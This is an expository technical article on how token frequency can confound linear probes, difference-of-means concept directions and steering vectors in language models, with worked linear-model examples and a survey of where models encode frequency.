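# Token frequency as a confound in linear probes and discovered feature directions

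## Token counts, activations and learned directions

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and researchers search those numbers for traces of concepts such as sentiment, truth or formality. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the numbers. Another is the concept direction, a vector along which examples of the concept score high and counterexamples score low. Both are learned from labelled examples, and the words in those examples usually differ in more than the concept, including how common they are. Language models also encode word frequency, so if the examples of a concept contain rarer words than the counterexamples, a probe or a direction can pick up rarity along with the concept, or instead of it.

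"Gorgeous" and "pretty" both praise someone's looks, but "gorgeous" is stronger. In *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) subtracted the language model BERT's vector for "pretty" from its vector for "gorgeous" and used the result as a direction of intensity for ranking other adjectives. "Gorgeous" is also the rarer word, and in 75% of the adjective scales they examined, the mildest word is more frequent than the most extreme one. A probe that learns to tell strong adjectives from mild ones could therefore do well just by separating rare words from common ones. In their tests, the intensity direction usually ranked adjectives better than word counts did, so it probably captures more than rarity, but the counts did well enough that frequency is still a real concern.

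### Counting tokens

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token frequency is how often a token occurs in a corpus, ideally the one on which the model trained. Token counts typically follow a Zipfian distribution, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes. A token's count is then roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common token occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. A few tokens make up a large part of any text, and most of the vocabulary is rare.

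This skew is one reason researchers work with the logarithm of token frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki give counts for four adjectives from a Google collection of web text: 276 million for "good", 10 million for "awesome", 65 million for "bad" and 4 million for "horrible". The gap between "good" and "awesome" is more than four times the gap between "bad" and "horrible" in raw counts, but the two gaps are similar in base-10 logarithms, at 1.4 and 1.2. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of grammar tests with controlled word frequency, uses a logarithmic scale called the Zipf scale. One point on it is a tenfold difference in frequency, and a value of 3 means about one occurrence per million words.

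Any frequency figure is an estimate. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, point out that no single corpus represents the experience of all speakers. They calculate frequency both with wordfreq, a software library that pools several large sources, and from the training text of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The two estimates correlated almost equally well with human ratings of metaphor novelty (0.66 and 0.63), so the choice of corpus hardly mattered for that question. It could matter more for a model whose training text differs greatly from everyday language.

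Researchers also have to decide what to count. *FreqBLiMP* counts each form of a verb separately, such as "walks", "walked" and "walking". A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces has no token count of its own, so Momen and Zarrieß counted occurrences of the whole sequence of pieces.

### From activations to directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the residual stream as the representation that passes from one layer to the next. An activation depends on context, so "hot" gets a different vector in "hot soup" than in "hot topic". Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, called a static word embedding. The clearest demonstrations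 of frequency effects concern static embeddings, and extending them to activations requires separate evidence.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Write $E_v$ for the row of token $v$ and $h$ for the final activation. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) gives the step from activation to probability, which, with the signs turned round, reads

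$$\log P(v \mid x) = E_v \cdot h - \log \sum_{u} e^{E_u \cdot h},$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $u$ runs over the vocabulary. The second term is the same for every token, so differences between tokens come entirely from the scores $E_v \cdot h$. These scores are on a logarithmic scale. Adding 2.3 to a token's score makes it ten times as likely relative to any other token. This is the second reason for using log frequency: a model that has to reproduce the frequencies of its training text must do so in units of this kind.

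A direction is a vector $w$ in the space of activations, and an activation's score on it is the inner product $w^\top h$. The simplest way to obtain one is the difference of means. Given $N$ examples of the concept and $M$ counterexamples, with activations $h_i^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{-}.$$

With one word on each side, this is the subtraction of "pretty" from "gorgeous". A linear probe arrives at its direction by fitting instead. For a yes-or-no concept it commonly has the form

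$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. For a quantity such as log frequency, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$. The fitted $w$ and the difference of means generally point different ways, even on the same examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows one link between them, the Fisher discriminant $w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. It corrects the difference of means for the ways in which activations vary among examples with the same label.

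A steering vector is a direction $v$ that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it generates text, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes $v$ from either a difference of means or the weights of a probe. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, uses the same vector to detect a concept and to steer towards it. If the choice of examples introduces token rarity into the vector, steering adds that rarity component to the activations.

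Activations carry information about token frequency. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained regression probes on two Pythia models to predict the log frequency of the current token. On tokens held out from probe training, the probe at the best layer explained about 89% of the variance in each model, even though the token counts came from Wikipedia rather than the models' training data. A vector like the one those probes learned is a frequency direction, meaning that scores on it rise or fall with log frequency.

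### Three claims that frequency can undermine

A confound is a variable that varies with the concept in the data and could produce the same result on its own. Frequency can confound a probe only if the examples and counterexamples differ in frequency and the activations encode that difference. The first condition depends on how the researcher chose the words. The second holds easily, at least in Pythia. How much the confound matters depends on which of three conclusions the researcher wants to draw.

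The most modest claim is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may detect frequency instead. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe can predict the category by identifying the word. For the adjectives, high accuracy would show that these labels are predictable on these words. If the probe relied on rarity, it would fail on "huge", which is strong but common, and on "comely", which is mild but rare.

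A stronger claim is that a particular direction represents the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a short argument for why accuracy cannot establish this. Let $T$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be 1 or 0 for a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the concept that may correlate with it. Compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

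Suppose $T$ marks strong adjectives, $N$ marks rare ones and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then $s_2$ is 1.5 for a strong rare word, 1 for a strong common word, 0.5 for a mild rare word and 0 for a mild common word. Every strong word outranks every mild one, so both scores classify perfectly, but $s_2$ also changes with rarity when strength is fixed.

Klein also measured how much this happens in practice, with nuisances other than frequency. In one experiment, probes were trained to separate biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using data in which gender went along with occupation 90% of the time. Klein then changed only the person's gender in each test biography. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent accuracy, this shifted the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, so accuracy could not be used to tell which probes were more sensitive to gender.

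A related concept can confound a probe in the same way when it determines the label. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) give the example of 23 × 17 = 391. The last digit, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by decoding this partial product. They found geometric shapes such as helices in the activations of three models doing arithmetic, removed the related concepts, and checked whether the evidence for each shape survived. Nearly all the concepts were decodable, but only 19% of the shapes met their criterion for belonging to the concept under study, which was that the evidence had to grow after the removal. This criterion is strict, and the percentage depends on which related concepts they listed.

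The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. A probe cannot show this, because it only observes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal is decodable there, but earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features that lined up best with the probe.

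Intervening on the direction is better evidence, but an effect on the output does not settle what the direction represents, because token frequency can confound this test too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that an added vector has an approximately linear effect on the output scores, so the scores for $h + d$ are close to the scores for $h$ plus the scores for $d$ alone. A vector built from strong and mild adjectives might thus raise the scores of rare tokens in general. The text would sound more intense, and a reader could attribute the change to the concept when it was due to token rarity. Kumar and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where shapes that belonged to the concept and shapes inherited from a related one changed the output about equally often.

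### Frequency of what?

So far "frequency" has mostly meant the frequency of the current token, the one at whose position the model computes the activation. The activation at "gorgeous" can encode how common "gorgeous" is, but it also helps to predict the next token, which has its own frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds that when a model is less confident about the next token, its output probabilities tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies of the corpus. An activation at an uncertain point in a sentence may therefore raise the predicted probability of common tokens, even if the current token is rare.

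A word's predictability in context also differs from its frequency, although the two are closely correlated early in training. Momen and Zarrieß measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. After 128 training steps, surprisal in the smallest Pythia model had a correlation of 0.95 with negative log frequency in the training data. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to about 0.6.

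Token counts do not determine how frequent a phrase is. The token "up" has a single count, but verb+"up" phrases range from rare to common. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports that the representation of "up" in frequent phrases diverges from its representation elsewhere. Matching examples on the frequency of "up" would not control for this effect.

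A tokenizer can split the name of a person, place or thing into fragments, and the counts of those fragments are almost useless for estimating how often people write about it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower", which can be split into pieces such as "The", "E" and "iff". The relevant measure is entity popularity, which is how often people mention the entity or look it up. Researchers often estimate it from Wikipedia page views. For facts, how often two entities appear together may also matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that two models, OLMo and GPT-J, form linear representations of factual relations only when the subject and object occur together often enough in the training text.

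These distinctions determine which control makes sense. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations at the full stop of true and false statements. The current token is the same in every example, so its frequency cannot explain the probe's accuracy. But the true statements might mention better-known people and places than the false ones.

### Concepts that go with frequency anyway

Many concepts are associated with word frequency in the language itself, so no choice of examples can remove the association entirely. Formal words are often rarer than their everyday equivalents ("commence" against "start"). People become familiar with words by encountering them, so familiarity depends partly on frequency, and unfamiliar words are harder to read. An adjective's meaning plausibly affects its frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki reason that writers have fewer occasions to use extreme adjectives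 because they apply to fewer things. For example, awesome things are only a subset of good things. Word frequency also predicted human ratings of metaphor novelty in Momen and Zarrieß's data, and did so better than surprisal at every model size.

Other associations exist only in a particular dataset. In the Amazon reviews that Klein used, writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive reviews (68%) and negative ones (66%). Klein resampled the reviews so that self-reference and sentiment agreed 90% of the time, and sentiment probes trained on them became sensitive to self-reference. Adding or removing a first-person reference typically moved the score by 12% to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. With balanced training data, the most accurate probes showed little net shift.

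A correlation between a direction's scores and log frequency is therefore ambiguous. It is expected if the direction represents familiarity, but needs an explanation if the direction represents truth. It is more informative to hold one variable fixed and vary the other, by comparing strong and mild adjectives of equal frequency, or rare and common adjectives of equal strength. Such pairs are fairly easy to find for adjective strength but much harder for familiarity, because few words are both rare and familiar.

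## How a frequency imbalance tilts a direction

How far a frequency imbalance moves a learned direction depends on the size of the imbalance, how strongly the model encodes frequency, and the method that finds the direction. A small linear model is enough to work through all of this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum of vectors, one per feature of the text, each multiplied by the value of that feature. Keep two features, a concept and log frequency, and count everything else as noise:

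$$h = c\,u + b f\,v + \varepsilon.$$

Here $c$ is a word's concept score, $f$ is the base-10 logarithm of its frequency, $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. The number $b$ is how far the activation moves along $v$ when a word is ten times as common. Real activations are more complicated, and a researcher would have to measure $b$ for each model and layer.

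### The difference of means

With enough words on each side, the noise averages out of the difference of means, which leaves

$$d = \Delta c\,u + b\,\Delta f\,v,$$

where $\Delta c$ is the gap in mean concept score and $\Delta f$ is the gap in mean log frequency. If the examples are the rarer words, as strong adjectives usually are, $\Delta f$ is negative and the direction tilts towards rarity. When $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the cosine between $d$ and the concept direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is

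$$\cos(d,u) = \frac{\Delta c}{\sqrt{\Delta c^2 + b^2 \Delta f^2}}.$$

Neither the noise nor the number of words appears in this formula. Longer lists with the same imbalance give a more precise estimate of the same tilted direction.

For example, if $\Delta c = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\Delta f = 0.6$, then $d = u + 1.2v$. This gap of 0.6 is a fourfold difference in frequency, less than half the gap between "good" and "awesome". Since $d$ has length 1.56, its cosine is 0.64 with the concept and 0.77 with frequency. A researcher would name this direction after the concept, but it points more towards frequency. The concept and frequency components would be equal at a gap of 0.5, about a threefold difference.

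The numbers are illustrative, but real difference-of-means vectors do contain several things. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found rejection directions inside a vector for the concept "unsafe", and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where one type of concept vector points along a mixture of confounding and causal concepts if their labels correlate. The usual precaution is to learn the confound's vector from samples of a single class. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests for such mixing by planting a known topic direction as a nuisance and measuring its cosine with the steering vector. The same test would work with a frequency direction.

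### The linear discriminant

The Fisher discriminant multiplies $d$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. Suppose that all words in a class have the same concept score, that their log frequencies have standard deviation $s$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + b^2 s^2\, v v^\top.$$

The variance is $\sigma^2$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2 + b^2 s^2$ along $v$. Multiplying by the inverse divides each part of $d$ by the variance along it:

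$$w \propto \frac{\Delta c}{\sigma^2}\,u + \frac{b\,\Delta f}{\sigma^2 + b^2 s^2}\,v.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance along $v$ is $1 + 4 \times 0.64 = 3.56$. The frequency part shrinks from 1.2 to 0.34, and the cosine with the concept rises to 0.95.

The discriminant discounts frequency because frequency is a weak clue to the label. The class averages differ by 0.6, but words within a class typically lie about 0.8 from their average, so the two lists overlap heavily. If log frequencies are normally distributed, assigning each word to the class with the nearer average would be right about 65% of the time. That is better than chance, so the discriminant keeps some weight on frequency. Regressing log frequency out of the activations would remove that weight in this example. If all the words in a class were equally common, $s$ would be zero and the discriminant would not discount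 frequency. The spread within classes also makes the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, nearly parallel to the frequency direction here, with a cosine of 0.99.

Ordinary linear probes behave much the same way. *High dimensional gaussian classification* (2008) gives the discriminant as the optimal rule for two Gaussian groups with a common covariance. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that logistic regression finds the same direction under those conditions, given unlimited data.

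The discount gets weaker as the noise grows. At a noise variance of 10, the variances along $u$ and $v$ are nearly equal, at 10 and 12.56, and the discriminant's cosine with the concept falls to 0.72. Regularisation can have the same effect. Activations often have thousands of coordinates, and a few hundred words are too few to estimate their covariance reliably, so it is common to add a constant to the variance in every direction. Adding 9 in the example gives exactly the direction found at noise variance 10.

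At a low noise variance of 0.1, the discriminant classifies 95% of words correctly and the difference of means 73%, because variation in frequency makes the classes overlap along the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern, in which two sets of activations overlap considerably along the difference of means even though another linear classifier separates them fairly well.

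A probe can also use frequency even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. Suppose the nearest points are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, with the concept as the first coordinate and frequency as the second. A boundary based on the concept alone classifies both correctly and is at distance 1 from each. A diagonal boundary that also uses frequency is 1.41 away, so it gives a larger margin, provided the other points are far enough away. Frequency has to separate the classes only at these nearest points. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary after long training on separable data, and data with more coordinates than words are almost always separable. The paper's experiments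 concern concepts such as gender and negation, so applying the result to frequency is an inference from the proof.

### Balanced lists and overlapping directions

So far $u$ and $v$ have been perpendicular. If they are not, a direction can respond to frequency even when the lists are perfectly balanced. Suppose their cosine is 0.5 and $\Delta f = 0$. The difference of means is then exactly $u$, but its score is

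$$u^\top h = c + 2f \times 0.5 + u^\top\varepsilon = c + f + u^\top\varepsilon.$$

A tenfold rise in frequency raises the score by as much as the gap between the classes. The discriminant's direction is $u - 0.36v$. Subtracting part of $v$ reduces the interference, so a tenfold rise in frequency moves the discriminant's score by only about a third of the class gap.

Klein found evidence of this geometric effect with a different nuisance variable. In restaurant reviews, the directions for sentiment about the service and sentiment about the food had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. The geometry approximately predicted how much the difference-of-means direction for service sentiment would respond to changes in food sentiment, even when the two were uncorrelated in the training data. Whether concept and frequency directions overlap this much has to be measured for each concept.

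Garg and colleagues distinguish the two roles that $u$ and $w$ play here. A feature adds its representation vector to the activation, and a probe vector is used to read the feature back out. For accurate reading, the probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, but representation vectors can overlap with one another. In the balanced case, the discriminant is better for reading the concept, while $u$ is the right vector to add to change the concept alone.

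Marks and Tegmark similarly argue that logistic regression can miss the direction of truth, while the difference of means finds it, when another feature varies independently of truth and the two directions overlap. Their statements about cities are partly balanced, because they drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements. Sentences ending in "China", for instance, were therefore not disproportionately true.

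They then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction learned from the city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55.

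A discriminant is therefore a poor substitute for a steering vector, and the usual way of converting it into one brings the confound back. Neuroscientists multiply a decoder's weights by the covariance of the recorded signals to see which pattern of activity the decoder responds to, as in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*. In the two-direction example with unbalanced lists, this multiplication turns the discriminant back into the difference of means, which has a cosine of 0.77 with the frequency direction.

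### Accuracy on held-out words

Researchers usually test a probe on words left out of training. If those words come from the same lists as the training words, they have the same frequency gap, so frequency helps on the test just as it did in training. The table gives the expected accuracy in the two-direction example, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular, unit noise and normally distributed log frequencies. The last column is for a test in which both classes have the same average frequency.

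| Direction | Cosine with concept | Cosine with frequency | Accuracy, same lists | Accuracy, equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ($u$) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 69% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 0.64 | 0.77 | 69% | 58% |
| Discriminant | 0.95 | 0.32 | 72% | 66% |
| Frequency ($v$) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 62% | 50% |

On words from the same lists, the difference of means is as accurate as the pure concept direction. The discriminant is the most accurate, partly because it uses frequency. Cross-validation would not change this, since every random split of the lists preserves the frequency gap on average. The frequency direction is slightly less accurate than the true log frequencies, which give 65%, because the activations contain noise.

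Accuracy didn't reliably predict a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance in Klein's experiments either. Among the more accurate probes trained on correlated data, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

Marks and Tegmark demonstrated the same problem with text probability, which is related to token frequency but depends on context. They trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, without using truth labels. The probes accurately separated true from false Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where the correlation is negative. A researcher who tested only on the translations could have mistaken a probability probe for a truth probe.

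Testing a probe on a different dataset can expose a frequency confound, but a drop in accuracy does not identify the cause. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% fall in performance when language proficiency probes were tested on new collections of learners' writing, and attributes it to the probes' reliance on cues such as language and topic. Word frequency is another plausible cue for proficiency. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes deception probes trained on role-playing scenarios and tested on scenarios about insider trading and deliberate underperformance, which differ from the training scenarios in many ways besides vocabulary.

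A test that targets a specific confound is more informative. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), several lie-detection probes did badly on a set of tests that included one for text likelihood, while others still worked well. An equal-frequency test targets word frequency in the same way, and it distinguishes the first two directions in the table.

### Control tasks

Another common check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to test whether a probe is merely memorising words. They used ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, and 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control, they gave each word type a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a preposition and "run" an adjective. These labels follow no linguistic pattern,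 so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations.

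When labels correlate with another property, such as token frequency, high selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes the target property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to be. Random labels are independent of frequency on average, so a probe that reads only frequency gains no advantage on the control task but benefits from the imbalance on the real task. In the two-direction example, such a probe would score 62% on the real labels and about 50% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity of about 12 points due entirely to frequency.

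The control is even less informative when the training and test words differ, as they often do in experiments with word lists. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on the control only for words it saw in training. If no test word occurs in training, every probe scores at chance on the control, and selectivity is accuracy minus chance.

Control tasks have problems even as tests of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them by returning the label stored for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Neither problem involves frequency imbalance, and solving both would not remove the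 confound.

Control tasks are more useful when frequency itself is the target. Every token has a fixed frequency, so a probe could in principle memorise it token by token. Wang and colleagues therefore ran control tasks alongside their frequency probes in Pythia, assigning each token a random label. A control for a frequency imbalance between two word lists would need random labels that depend on frequency as much as the real ones do. A probe's accuracy on new words with those labels would show how much it can gain from the imbalance alone.

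### Confound, component or cause

Removing frequency from a direction is right only if frequency is not part of the concept. Frequency is clearly distinct from truth, because a true statement stays true when a word in it is replaced with a rarer synonym. Its truth score should therefore not change. Frequency is probably distinct from adjective strength too, even though the two are associated in the language. In the linear model, frequency is a confound when $b\,\Delta f$ adds to the difference of means but $f$ is not part of the definition of $c$.

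Frequency is part of familiarity. One could write the concept score as $c = \gamma f + r$, where $\gamma f$ is the familiarity that comes from encountering a word often and $r$ is everything else, such as having learned it in childhood. Lists with equal frequencies would cancel the first term and leave a direction for $r$ alone, which may be worth studying, but calling it the familiarity direction would be misleading. Whether frequency is part of formality is less clear, because a researcher could define formality by the situations in which people use a word or partly by how unusual the word is. Researchers therefore need to define the concept before they control for frequency.

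Frequency can also be a cause, because a model learns more about words that it sees more often. *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark of word inflection in Modern Greek, uses relatively rare words because a model may produce the right form of a common one by recalling it from training instead of applying the rule. Inventing words would rule out recall completely, but models often respond to invented words with the inflected form of a frequent real word. These are findings about outputs. The corresponding effect on activations would be a concept signal whose strength $k(f)$ depends on frequency:

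$$h = k(f)\,c\,u + b f\,v + \varepsilon.$$

If $k$ is 1 for common words and 0.3 for rare ones, a probe that points exactly along $u$ would classify 69% of the common words correctly but only 56% of the rare ones, even with the best threshold for each group. Poor accuracy on rare words therefore does not by itself show that a probe relies on frequency. If the probe relies on frequency, it gives rare words systematically higher or lower scores than common words with the same label, and the shift goes the same way in both classes. If the model has instead learned the concept less well for rare words, the scores of the two classes are closer together for those words.

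Frequency can be a cause and a confound in the same dataset. A model may represent the truth of statements about famous people more clearly because its training data mentions them more often, and the dataset's true statements may also mention famous people more often than its false ones. Comparing true and false statements about equally famous people removes the imbalance, and repeating the comparison at several levels of fame shows how much the signal depends on frequency. *FreqBLiMP* applies this design to grammar, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts at each of three levels of word frequency.

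## Where trained language models encode token frequency

In the linear model $h = c\,u + b f\,v + \varepsilon$, unbalanced word lists tilt a concept direction only if $b$ is above zero, so it matters where and how strongly a real model's activations vary with token frequency. At each position a model reads one token and predicts another, and the frequencies of these two tokens can be encoded in different layers.

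### Why output scores need log frequency

Theory is clearest about the predicted token. Suppose a model has to predict the next token with no context at all. Let $p_v$ be the share of token $v$ in the training text and $q_v$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is

$$-\sum_v p_v \log q_v = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v + \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. The best prediction is therefore the token distribution itself. Probabilities come from the scores $E_v \cdot h$, so the final activation $h_0$ for an empty context has to satisfy

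$$E_v \cdot h_0 = \log p_v + C$$

for every token, with the same constant $C$. In the web counts that Garí Soler and Apidianaki used, "good" is about 28 times as common as "awesome", so its score would have to be 3.3 higher. A model has a lot to gain from getting this right. In English Wikipedia, the ten most frequent tokens account for about 23–25% of the total under the tokenizers of the four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025).

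With a context $x$, Bayes' rule splits the ideal score in two:

$$\log P(v \mid x) = \log p_v + \log\frac{P(x \mid v)}{P(x)}.$$

The log frequency term is the same in every context. The other term is larger when the preceding text is more typical of places where $v$ comes next, and after "The view from the summit was" it may well make up the 3.3 that "awesome" lacks. This decomposition is an identity about probabilities, so a network could produce the sum without storing the two terms separately. A simple way to store them separately would be to include $h_0$ in every final activation, so that $h = h_0 + g(x)$ and only $g(x)$ depends on the context.

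If a model did exactly that, $h_0$ would cancel out of a difference of means, because the examples and counterexamples would contain it equally. Frequency could enter the direction only through differences in $g(x)$. But the inner products of the rows $E_v$ with $h_0$ rise with log frequency, so a direction learned from the output embeddings of two word lists picks up any difference in frequency between the lists.

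### The frequency direction in embeddings

A LessWrong post, *LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings*, reports a search for a direction that encodes token frequency in 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, including instruction-tuned models and code models. For each model, the author computed the principal components of the embedding matrix, regressed log frequency on each component separately, and combined the components with a significant relation into a single vector. Tokens' scores on that vector typically correlated with log frequency at about 0.9. The token counts came from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, rather than from each model's training data. The correlation was weakest for the CodeGemma models, which the author attributes to their training data being different from ordinary web text.

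The post describes no test on held-out tokens, so these correlations measure how well the vector fits the tokens used to compute it. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the result in a model such as GPT-2 small, which has 768 embedding coordinates and 50,257 tokens. With those sizes, a regression on pure noise would give a correlation of only about 0.12.

Overfitting is a bigger worry for the one check against known training data. The author trained two small models on the works of Shakespeare, with one character per token, and these models gave the highest correlation of all. But the text contains only a few dozen distinct characters, and a regression with enough components can fit that many points closely regardless of what the embeddings encode.

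The theoretical argument covers only the output matrix. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for input and output, but others have separate ones, and the post reports high correlations for both matrices. In some models, the input embeddings had the higher correlation. An input embedding represents the token that the model is reading, so it needs a different explanation. The author guesses that frequency helps the model learn which tokens tend to follow which.

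A commenter suggested that the direction might instead reflect how much training each embedding received. Training provides no information about an input token that never occurs, so that token's embedding may stay close to its random starting value. Rarity would then amount to a lack of learned features. The author agreed for tokens that occur at most twice, and noted that the two rarest characters in the Shakespeare experiment were large outliers. This explanation does not obviously account for a relation that holds across the whole vocabulary, including tokens that occur thousands or millions of times.

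### The last layer

The obvious candidate for $h_0$ is a constant that the network adds to every final activation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found such a constant in BERT and GPT-2. Near the output, both models normalise the activation, rescale each coordinate and add a learned bias vector $\beta$, which is the same in every context. The bias contributes $E_v \cdot \beta$ to the score of token $v$. In GPT-2 small, this contribution had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training corpus.

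Removing the bias raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base. After GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on abstracts of machine learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell slightly.

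The bias matters much less in larger versions of GPT-2. In the two largest, removing it raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17, so most of the frequency term must come from elsewhere in those models. Many later models have no such bias. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and five of them (Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5) lack it.

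In most of the eight models, a few outlier dimensions have a similar function. Macocco and colleagues ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted a last-layer dimension as an outlier if its typical size was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers out of several thousand dimensions.

Pythia-12B has 36 outlier coordinates. Setting them to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. Without the outliers, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504, and the rank correlation between how often it predicted a token and how common that token was fell from 0.70 to 0.53. When only the outliers were kept and everything else was zeroed, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for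 about 30% of the passages.

These outlier coordinates work much like the constant $h_0$. When Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, they still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicted a common word. The other coordinates added more to the score of "States". Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token that gets nothing, so when a rarer word fits, the other coordinates must favor it strongly enough to outweigh that difference.

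However, the outliers are unlikely to cancel perfectly in a difference of means. Several of them rose or fell with the frequency of the predicted token, and they are so large that even a small proportional change in one could noticeably affect a concept direction.

The pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the outliers' contributions to the score of a common token roughly cancelled out, and removing the outliers barely affected accuracy. In StableLM 12B, removing them hurt accuracy but narrowed the range of predicted tokens, whereas removal usually widens it.

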